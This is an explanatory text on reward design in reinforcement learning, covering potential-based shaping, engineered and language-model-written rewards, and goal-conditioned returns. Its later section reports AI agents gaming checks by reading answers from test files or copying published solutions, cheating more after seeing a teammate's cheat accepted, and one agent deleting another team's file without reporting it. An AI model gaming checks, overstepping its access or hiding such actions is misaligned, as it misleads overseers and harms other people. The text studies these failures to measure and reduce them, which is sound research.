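Advice is often about actions, such as "move right in this state", so researchers have extended the potential from states to state-action pairs, Φ(s, a). The shaped Q-value is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The subtracted term now differs between actions, so the action with the highest shaped Q-value may not be the best one. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

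An older method, dynamic potential-based advice, turned any advice into a potential of this kind by learning Φ(s, a) during training. Its inventors argued that if Φ started at zero, the agent had nothing to add back. Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in the proof. The agent must add back the current Φ, which moves away from zero as soon as learning begins. They tested the method on a 2×2 grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal, and the agent never settled on the best route, even with extra exploration. Adding back the current Φ restored the guarantee, but good advice then made learning slower than no advice.

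Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions using the sum of the two, with a weight on the advice values that falls from 1 to 0 during training. In their tests, PIES sped up learning with good advice and recovered from bad advice. However, they tuned the length of the decline separately for each case, to about 50 episodes for good advice on the small grid and 5 for bad. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't do that. PIES has a clear advantage for anyone reading the results, because the training reward is the same as the task reward.

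Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. They started with an agent that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps it explore but can change which policy is best. One potential-based method gives the bonus during the episode and takes all of it back on the last step. Because of discounting, cancelling a first-step bonus in a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99 requires a last-step penalty about 23,000 times as large. Agents trained this way never scored a point. In the version of PIES that Forbes and colleagues tested, the weight multiplied the bonus itself and reached zero halfway through training. Scores were good at first, dropped as the weight neared zero and did not recover.

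The ADOPS method lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions. It estimates the task value and the bonus value separately. When an action looks worse than the current policy on the task alone, ADOPS cuts the bonus just enough that the action still looks worse with the bonus included. When an action looks at least as good on the task alone, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to keep it at least as good overall. A variant that phases in these corrections during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each), and every variant beat PIES.

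The ADOPS guarantee is weaker in two ways. It assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training doesn't end in a policy that a small change would improve. It also covers only the optimal policies. Two imperfect agents can collect different amounts of bonus, so ranking them by training return may put them in the wrong order. This can't happen with a fixed potential that is zero at the end of each episode.

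### What happens before the agent is optimal

The 1999 theorem compares finished policies, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent improves, how it behaves while learning, or whether it reaches a good policy within a realistic amount of training.

*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) tests shaping on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car loses 1 per step until it reaches the top on the right. One of the paper's potentials rewards being further to the right, which is a flawed guide because the car has to back away first to build up speed. Agents with this potential had an average task return of −379 over the first fifth of training, against −785 without shaping, but −290 over the last fifth, against −185 without shaping. Averaged over the whole run, agents with the flawed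 potential did slightly better. Both kinds of agent have the same optimal policy, but a comparison after 100 episodes depends on which part of the learning curve the researcher reports.

All the experience in that study came from random actions, so the potential couldn't guide exploration. The early gain must have come from information spreading faster between states. When the agent acts on its own estimates, the potential also affects which experience it gathers, and small details matter.

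*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) studies the effect of adding a constant k to the potential of every non-terminal state. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it changes the reward on every non-terminal step by −(1 − γ)k, which can determine whether an action the agent has just tried looks better or worse than the ones it hasn't.

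The first experiment used V∗ as the potential on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. An optimal move then earns 0 and any other move earns less, so the best action in each state should be obvious. A Q-learning agent with initial Q-values of 0 soon found the way. With initial values of −1 or 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Initial values that are too high make the agent try every action in every state, possibly several times, while values that are too low make it repeat whichever mediocre action it happened to try first.

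The next experiments used a potential based on distance and varied the initial values and the constant. When only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the initial values. With a reward of −1 per step, results were mixed even with the matching constant. That constant required large negative potentials, which made ending an episode very rewarding wherever it happened. In some runs, the agent repeatedly returned to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

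The constant also mattered for DQN agents. In Mountain Car, agents succeeded reliably only with potentials that added 0 or 1 to each step's reward, and adding 1, which offsets the loss of 1 per step, worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, adding any positive constant kept performance close to zero.

### The MiniGrid experiments

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most careful test of these effects so far. They trained 160 agents with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, using ten seeds for each combination of task, view and reward. They preregistered each experiment's conditions, measures and statistical tests.

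The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent must cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the route. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single opening replaces the wall, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes in every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only an area of 7×7 or 5×5 cells around it. It has 324 steps to reach the goal and earns between 0.1 and 1 for doing so, with more for reaching it sooner.

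Some agents received only this sparse reward, and others also received shaping from one of two potentials. The Euclidean potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the shortest-path potential is minus the length of the shortest route around walls and lava. Both equal −1 at the start and 0 at the goal and in lava. The researchers computed these distances from a map that the agents couldn't see. The theorem still applies, because the sum telescopes along every path regardless of what the agent can see.

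A fourth group received a bonus that was not potential-based. It rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize moving away again.

The main measure was the success rate on the unshaped task, averaged over the whole of training.

| Task and view | Sparse | Euclidean | Shortest path | Non-potential bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
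| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

The shortest-path potential helped on LavaCrossing, although its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The evidence was stronger with the smaller view (p = 0.007). Agents trained with the sparse reward soon learned to avoid lava, and most of their later failures came from running out of time before they found the opening. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the opening, whereas the straight-line distance often leads them up to the lava beside it. Part of the benefit may come from information about the map that the agent otherwise lacks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test giving the agent the distance directly.

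None of the 20 agents with the non-potential bonus learned either task. Their final greedy policies looped in almost every episode. An agent that steps back and forth between two neighbouring cells collects a bonus on each loop, for a discounted total of about 2.0, at least as much as it can get by reaching the goal. Under potential-based shaping, the step back would have lost almost exactly what the step forward gained. These agents had the same information about distance as the Euclidean group, so the failure comes from the form of the bonus. They also had the lowest rate of deaths in lava early in training (0.077), which on its own would have looked like caution.

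Potential-based shaping made training less safe. With the 7×7 view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the Euclidean one. With the 5×5 view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. The lava was attractive for the same reason as the pit on the map. A terminal state has a potential of zero, so stepping into lava from a cell with a potential of −0.5 earns 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, and the task reward makes success better, but the agent has to reach the goal a few times before it can learn that. Lowering the potential of the cells beside the lava did not help, and the death rate was 56.3%. In a simulation these deaths waste only computing time, but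 with a real robot they could matter more than the final policy.

Shaping could add little on SimpleCrossing because the sparse reward already worked well. With the 5×5 view, the Euclidean potential made learning significantly slower, and three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned. In those three runs, episodes that ran out of time had a total training reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal had only 2.11 to 2.14. The training return would therefore have risen as the agent stopped reaching the goal.

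This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the logged totals are undiscounted. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The second is positive on every step when the potential is negative, even if the agent only turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, and it is larger further from the goal. At the starting distance it adds 0.01 per step, or up to 3.24 over 324 steps, compared with a total of about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Discounting restores the correct order, because an episode that runs out of time has a discounted shaped return of at most 1, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps has about 1.8. Even with a valid potential, the guarantee therefore covers only returns computed with the same γ as the shaping, but the returns in training logs are commonly undiscounted sums.

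Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this reward for standing still caused the loops by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. They chose this test after seeing the failures, so it is exploratory. The shift, of a kind that Müller and Kudenko had studied, turns the small reward for idling into a small penalty. With it, episodes that ran out of time collected less shaping reward than successful ones, which is the right order. But two of the ten agents still never learned, whereas none failed to learn with the sparse reward, and the average rate of looping across all ten was about the same as before. The cause remains unknown. An agent with a small view may be unable to learn the shaped values, because they depend on a position it can't see. Another possible cause is that PPO rescales rewards during training, which also changes the size of the shaping signal. The study used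 only one PPO configuration and two small tasks, so it isn't evidence of how common such failures are elsewhere.

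## Engineered rewards that change the task

Most designers who add rewards to a task do so without using a potential. They give the agent a reward for picking up a key, subtract something for wasted fuel, or adjust weights until the behaviour looks right. Without a potential, the best policy for the training reward may not be the best for the task reward. The training reward becomes a proxy for what the designer wants, and the training return measures how well the agent does on that proxy.

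An agent can sometimes raise its proxy return in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider both terms unfair to the agent, since it has correctly optimized a flawed reward.

### What common additions do to the return

A milestone bonus rewards the agent only once for reaching a subgoal, whereas the agent could repeatedly collect the non-potential bonus in the MiniGrid experiments. A milestone bonus can still change which policy is best. On the map with the pit, at γ = 0.9, a designer might add a one-time bonus of 0.3 for reaching M, which the safe route bypasses. The risky action yields the bonus half the time, so its return rises from 0.45 to 0.60, just above the safe action's 0.59.

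Bonuses that the agent can earn on every step do more damage, because they reward it for prolonging the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid task called DoorKey, in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which gave it a high return but a success rate of about 5%. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step of a long episode adds up to nearly 2, whereas reaching the goal earns at most 1 and stops the bonuses.

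Many tasks have several objectives, which designers usually multiply by weights and add up. The weights then determine how much risk is worth taking. If a completed car journey earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −c, a car that completes a journey with probability p has an expected return of p − c(1 − p). This is positive when the car completes more than c journeys per crash. Even with a penalty of 10, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once in eleven attempts. A weighted total also doesn't show the result for each objective, so two agents with equal returns may differ on every one.

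Some designers add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, as in the Montezuma's Revenge experiments. In Random Network Distillation (RND), a network with fixed random weights converts each state into a set of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict them. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large in states the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as the agent returns to them. The same behaviour therefore produces a lower training return late in training than early on. If an agent's task return rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while its novelty bonuses fall from 0.6 to 0.1, its training return drops from 0.8 to 0.6 even though the agent has become better at the task.

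A bonus that fades can still hurt performance within a limited training run. On a small version of DoorKey, Wang and colleagues obtained a success rate of 99.8% without a bonus. The rate was 100% when they multiplied the RND bonus by 0.01, but it fell to about 15% with a multiplier of 0.1 and under 5% with 0.5. On a larger version, the success rate was below 1% with all three multipliers.

Clipping rewards can also change the task. Suppose the agent on the map receives −10 for falling into the pit, which ends the episode, 1 for reaching G and −0.25 on every other step. Without discounting, the safe route has a return of 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25. The risky action has a return of 0.75 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, or −4.63 on average. Clipping each reward to the range from −1 to 1 changes only the penalty for the pit, but it gives the risky action a higher average return than the safe route.

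| Reward | Risky | Safe | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | −4.63 | −0.25 | Safe |
| Limited to between −1 and 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | Risky |
| Sign only, as in the Atari work | −0.50 | −4.00 | Risky |

Normalization is safer if it only divides every reward by the same positive number, which preserves the order of all policies. Many training programs divide by a running estimate instead, so the scale changes during training and early returns aren't comparable with late ones. Subtracting the average reward can change the order of policies because it acts as a penalty on every step. With a reward of 1 for reaching G, no discounting and a pit that ends the episode, the safe action has a return of 1 and the risky action 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 per step reduces the return of the six-step safe route to −0.2 and that of the risky action to 0.2.

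### How published driving rewards fared

Designers can find many of these problems before training by calculating the returns of a few imagined episodes. Knox and colleagues proposed eight such checks, which cover unsafe shaping, disagreement with human preferences, excessive tolerance of risk, loopholes, missing objectives, objectives counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete reporting. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them.

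At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalized it for changing lanes, which would also discourage it from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of these papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Most compared agents by measures other than return. If one of these agents crashes often, a reader can't tell whether it failed to learn the behaviour the reward encouraged or whether the reward encouraged behaviour that leads to crashes.

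Another check compares the returns of two episodes when people would agree on which is better. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine the episode with the crash had the higher return. Researchers have since turned this kind of comparison into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient.

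The two remaining rewards put the episodes in the right order but still gave driving a higher return than staying parked when crashes were too frequent. Knox and colleagues calculated the distance per crash at which the two returns are equal. With the simple reward above, that distance is (c + 0.5) times the length of a journey, so a crash penalty of 100 on 10-kilometre journeys corresponds to one crash every 1,005 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving had a higher return than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

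A designer could reply that a realistic crash penalty would stop the agent from learning, because a beginner crashes so often that it does best by staying parked, and then it never gains any experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its full value. By the end of training, the agent would be learning from the task reward itself. If the penalty were raised gradually, the training return might fall simply because the penalty for each crash had grown.

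All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues chose the reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward until the behaviour was satisfactory. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and length of time step, all of which affect the return.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

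*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the same habit outside driving research. In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then tested how this affects the result.

Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task return is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A designer sets the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and measured each agent by its task return. They then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and repeated the comparison. The rankings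 of the rewards were largely uncorrelated from one setup to another, so how well a reward worked with one algorithm was a poor guide to how well it would work with another.

Reward tuning weakens many comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune the reward while working with algorithm A and then run algorithm B on the same reward, A has an advantage that may have nothing to do with its quality. The same problem affects tests in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. Performance may fall only because they tuned the reward with that component in place.

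Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on the grid task. They found that 68% chose a reward overfitted to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% chose one whose best policy differed from the best policy for the task. Many had treated the reward as a grade for each situation, giving a higher number to having drunk than to being thirsty. But the algorithm adds the numbers up, so if having drunk earns almost as much as having eaten, an agent may do best by staying beside the water. These mistakes happened in a tiny world with four numbers to choose, so designers of larger rewards probably make them too.

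### When the proxy return rises and the task return falls

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the rewards gave the right objectives the wrong weights, some replaced an objective with a different measure, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and evaluated them on the task reward. For five of the nine, the task return fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

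In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a side road. The task is to keep the average commute short, but the proxy reward is the average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the side road and never merge. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived. For example, nine cars at 100 km/h and one standing still have an average speed of 90 km/h, which is higher than if all ten merged and slowed to 85 km/h.

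An engineer watching only the proxy return would have seen it improve steadily even as the behaviour changed. Testing the smaller agents on the task reward would have given little warning, because they were behaving sensibly. The proxy and the task reward were strongly positively correlated in most cases. This offers limited reassurance, because a correlation describes typical behaviour, while training searches for behaviour with an unusually high proxy return.

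More capable agents didn't always do worse at the task. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the task return was the game score. Larger agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their scores. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examined the problem mathematically and concluded that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize, and that even natural-looking simplifications of a reward often fail to meet them.

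### The case for engineered rewards

Despite these risks, designers have good reason to engineer rewards, because agents often can't learn from the task reward alone. On the larger DoorKey grid, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 2.3% for agents trained only on the sparse reward and 100% for agents with a hand-written one, even though the hand-written reward represented the task less faithfully.

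This suggests judging a reward by the agents it produces. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed doing so in 2009, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes their idea as

R∗ = the reward R that maximizes E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that a given algorithm learns from reward R, and F is the designer's own measure of how good that policy is. The task reward and R∗ can differ because the algorithm is imperfect. In a version of the food-and-water task, the best reward that Singh and colleagues found penalized hunger less when the agent had already drunk. Drinking isn't part of the goal, but rewarding it helped the agent learn to eat.

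The formula also makes R∗ depend on the algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found. An engineered reward is therefore best treated as part of the training method, like the learning rate. Knox and colleagues accept designing such a reward by trial and error, provided the designer defines the task reward separately and reports returns under both rewards.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to design reward functions by trial and error. The model receives a description of the task, and often the source code of the simulation, and writes one or more reward functions as short programs. The system checks that the programs run, trains an agent with each, measures the results and shows them to the model, which then writes an improved version.

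*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this loop with Eureka, an early system of this kind, on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. After a million training steps with each function, the best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best function, a weighted sum of terms for reaching, pressing and staying centred. It then showed the model how each term had changed during training and prompted it to revise the function.

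Wang and colleagues studied why such rewards fail. They had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write rewards for MiniGrid tasks and trained agents with PPO. In one condition the model wrote the reward once, and in another it could revise it up to three times after short trial runs, guided by a list of common mistakes and automatic warnings. The table gives average success rates over the last 100 episodes, with ten seeds per condition.

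| Task | Sparse reward only | Written once | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The rewards helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps, such as finding a key. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way, agents did best with no added reward. Writing the reward in a single attempt was also very unreliable. On DoorKey, different rewards from the same model gave success rates with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points, while retraining with the same reward changed the result by only 0.3 points.

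Two kinds of mistake were common. Some reward functions gave so much reward for ordinary steps that the goal hardly mattered, as with the agent that walked in circles. Others got details of the simulation wrong, such as which number stands for which action. A complete description of the simulation eliminated the detectable mistakes of the second kind.

To catch the first kind, the system issued a warning when the average training return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This simple rule can detect an agent that earns a high return without completing the task, but it also gives false alarms, because early in training an agent may collect bonuses for useful steps before it has learned to finish. In a small test with three seeds, turning the warning off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The rule also can't be used on tasks that have no success rate, such as running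 as fast as possible.

Much of the improvement probably came from telling the model which mistakes to avoid, and revision may have contributed less than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and average reward and asked it to improve its reward function, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding back the general list of mistakes, without any warnings about the particular reward, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining differences from the full method were too uncertain to count as evidence. In a further test with three language models, the one-shot prompt included the same list and description of the simulation, and none of the six comparisons showed a significant benefit from revision after correction for multiple tests.

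*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reaches a similar conclusion on a larger scale. It compares six published methods with equal training on simulated robots and finds few clear differences between them. One method, REvolve, did best in three of the four task groups. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted weights and left the reward's structure unchanged. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped: summarizing the feedback, showing the model its last four attempts, ranking rewards by task success, and keeping the version of each agent that had the highest return during training.

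The last of these choices is a legitimate use of the training return because it compares versions of one agent under one fixed reward, so the return means the same thing throughout. The version with the highest return might still not be the best at the task, but the return was a useful guide in these experiments. As with potentials, it would not make sense to use the return to choose between two reward functions, since a model could raise it just by writing larger numbers into the reward function.

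The comparison relied on the benchmarks' own scores, so two of the researchers also watched videos of the agents. On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained agents scored at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and both researchers judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was itself a proxy that didn't require walking. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

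With only two raters, both of them authors, this study can't show how common such behaviour is. People can also disagree about whether an odd gait matters, and the raters agreed less about naturalness than about task completion. The excessive force is a clearer failure, but it is hard to see in a video. Human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. A language model that judges agents from video alone would probably have the same difficulty.

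### Passed tests and completed tasks

Current AI agents face a similar gap when a program checks their work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking for such agents as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Under a pass/fail reward, an agent that passes by cheating receives the same reward as one that completes the task as intended.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the difference on a cybersecurity benchmark. Twenty-two models attempted 23 tasks that required breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. On average they passed 41.5% of the time, but a review of each attempt showed that they solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they had looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their rates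 of honest solutions, so ranking models by pass rate could put them in the wrong order. Strict instructions reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under at least one of the instructions.

The rate of cheating varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free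 space would have recorded a success.

One of the strongest models had the lowest rate of cheating, so these figures don't fit a simple rule that more capable agents cheat more. But they aren't a repeat of Pan and colleagues' experiment, in which the flawed reward stayed fixed and only the agent's capability changed. AI companies train their models on different rewards, and some train them specifically not to cheat.

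Cheating rates also depend on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often the same agents would cheat in a team.

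Human reviewers and language models can both miss cheating, so Efroni plants a known shortcut in each task and has a program detect whether the agent used it. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

### Reading a reward as evidence

In all these cases, the agent treats the reward as a complete statement of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent should treat it as evidence instead. A designer usually chooses a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, so it is strong evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence about anything absent from them.

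Suppose the designer had tested the reward on a version of the map without a pit, where the risky action always led to M. The reward was 1 for reaching G, with γ = 0.8, and had no term for pits. Adding a penalty of 10 for falling into a pit would have produced the same behaviour on that version, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that pits are harmless. When the agent later encounters the pit, the risky action is worth 0.40 under the literal reward and the safe one is worth 0.33. With the penalty, the risky action would be worth 0.40 − 5 = −4.6. An agent that considers both possible rewards and prepares for the worse case takes the safe route.

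Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability. They describe each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward by a list of weights, one per feature. If w∗ are the weights the designer really wants, the probability that the designer writes down the weights w is proportional to

exp(β E[w∗ · φ(ξ)])

where the average is over the paths an agent would take in the training environment if it followed w. In words, designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The number β says how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible w∗, given the w that the designer wrote.

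The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how an agent would behave under every reward the designer could have written. The researchers used two approximations. One compares the written reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other works out the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment and treats that behaviour as though the designer had demonstrated it β times.

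An agent that knows the probabilities can still be reckless. If a pit is as likely to be worth +10 as −10, the two values cancel out on average, so an agent that maximizes the average takes the risk. The researchers therefore had the agent draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the path with the best worst-case result across that sample.

They tested this in a grid world whose designer knew about grass, dirt and targets but not lava, which made up 5% of the test maps. Agents that reasoned about the designer's intent entered lava less often than agents that followed the reward literally, even without a sensor that identified lava. The advantage was smaller when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into the three known types, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target before the agent could recognise it as unfamiliar.

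One drawback of the method is that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unexpected benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the designer when it is unsure. Their version also works only for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and only in environments simple enough for the agent to plan in.

It also assumes that the designer's reward works well in the training environment. Booth and colleagues see their study as support for the basic idea, because the experts did write rewards as rough indications of what they wanted. But for more than half of those rewards, the best policy under the reward was the wrong one, even in the environment the experts were working on. β allows for random errors of this kind, but not for a habit many designers share, such as grading each situation separately. An agent that trusted such a designer too much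 would confidently infer the wrong goal.

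## Return when the goal is an input to the agent

In the examples so far, the goal was built into the reward, so an agent trained for one goal would have to be retrained for another. A goal-conditioned agent receives the goal as an input along with the state, so a single policy π(a | s, g) can pursue many goals. For example, a robot arm can take the coordinates of any target on a table and push a block there. Such an agent has a separate expected return for each goal. When a paper reports a single return, that number averages over goals, and it depends on which goals the researchers chose and how close the agent had to get to count as reaching one.

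### Goals, tolerances and values

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, define the problem with a goal space, which is the set of possible goals, and a function φ that gives the goal φ(s) achieved by each state s. They also set a tolerance ε, the greatest distance from the goal that still counts as success. The reward is

R(s, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

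The function φ usually discards most of the state. In one of their tasks, a robot arm's state has ten numbers, including velocities, but the goal is only the three coordinates of the arm's tip. An arm that sweeps through the target therefore achieves the same goal at that moment as one that stops there.

The goal-conditioned value V(s, g) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and is told to reach g. The best action can change with g. On the map with the pit, the safe route reaches G every time, but only the risky action can reach M.

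A universal value function approximator (UVFA), introduced by Schaul and colleagues in 2015, is a network that takes a state s and a goal g as inputs and estimates the expected return from s when the goal is g. Training works as in ordinary Q-learning, with the pair (s, g) in place of the state. The network can then estimate values for goals the agent was never given, but these estimates may be wrong.

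Papers also differ in how they reward reaching a goal. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives a reward of 1 on first arrival and nothing afterwards, so a goal that takes n steps to reach is worth γⁿ, one more factor of γ than in the earlier sections. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent at the goal once it arrives and continues to reward it, which multiplies every value by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Blier and Ollivier let the agent leave the goal, so their return measures the discounted time the agent spends near it.

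With the first convention and no randomness, a value converts into a distance. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.5 means the goal is about 69 steps away. The conversion fails when outcomes depend on chance. At γ = 0.9, the risky action has a value of 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41 for reaching G. That value would correspond to about 8.6 steps, but the agent either arrives in two steps or never arrives.

### An average over goals

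To get a single number, researchers average over goals. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, train their agents to maximize the expected discounted return when every goal is equally likely. More generally, if ρ(g) is the probability of commanding goal g, the return from a fixed start s₀ is

J = Σ ρ(g) V(s₀, g)

and a different ρ can put two agents in a different order.

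Suppose agent A reaches 95% of nearby goals and 20% of distant ones, while agent B reaches 80% and 50%. When they succeed, both take 5 steps to reach a nearby goal and 50 to reach a distant one. The table shows their success rates and discounted returns for three mixtures of goals, with γ = 0.98. The reward is 1 on arrival, and an arrival at step n is weighted by γⁿ⁻¹, as in the earlier sections.

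| Share of distant goals | Success rate, A | Success rate, B | Return, A | Return, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 35% | 56% | 0.23 | 0.30 |

B has a higher success rate than A once more than a third of the goals are distant. It has a higher discounted return only once about 55% are distant, because discounting shrinks the reward for distant goals. When the share is between a third and about 55%, B has the higher success rate but A has the higher discounted return.

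Some current maze benchmarks have goals that take about 3,000 steps to reach. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, reaching one of them adds less than a trillionth as much to the return as a nearby success. An agent could therefore learn to solve the whole maze with no visible change in its average discounted return.

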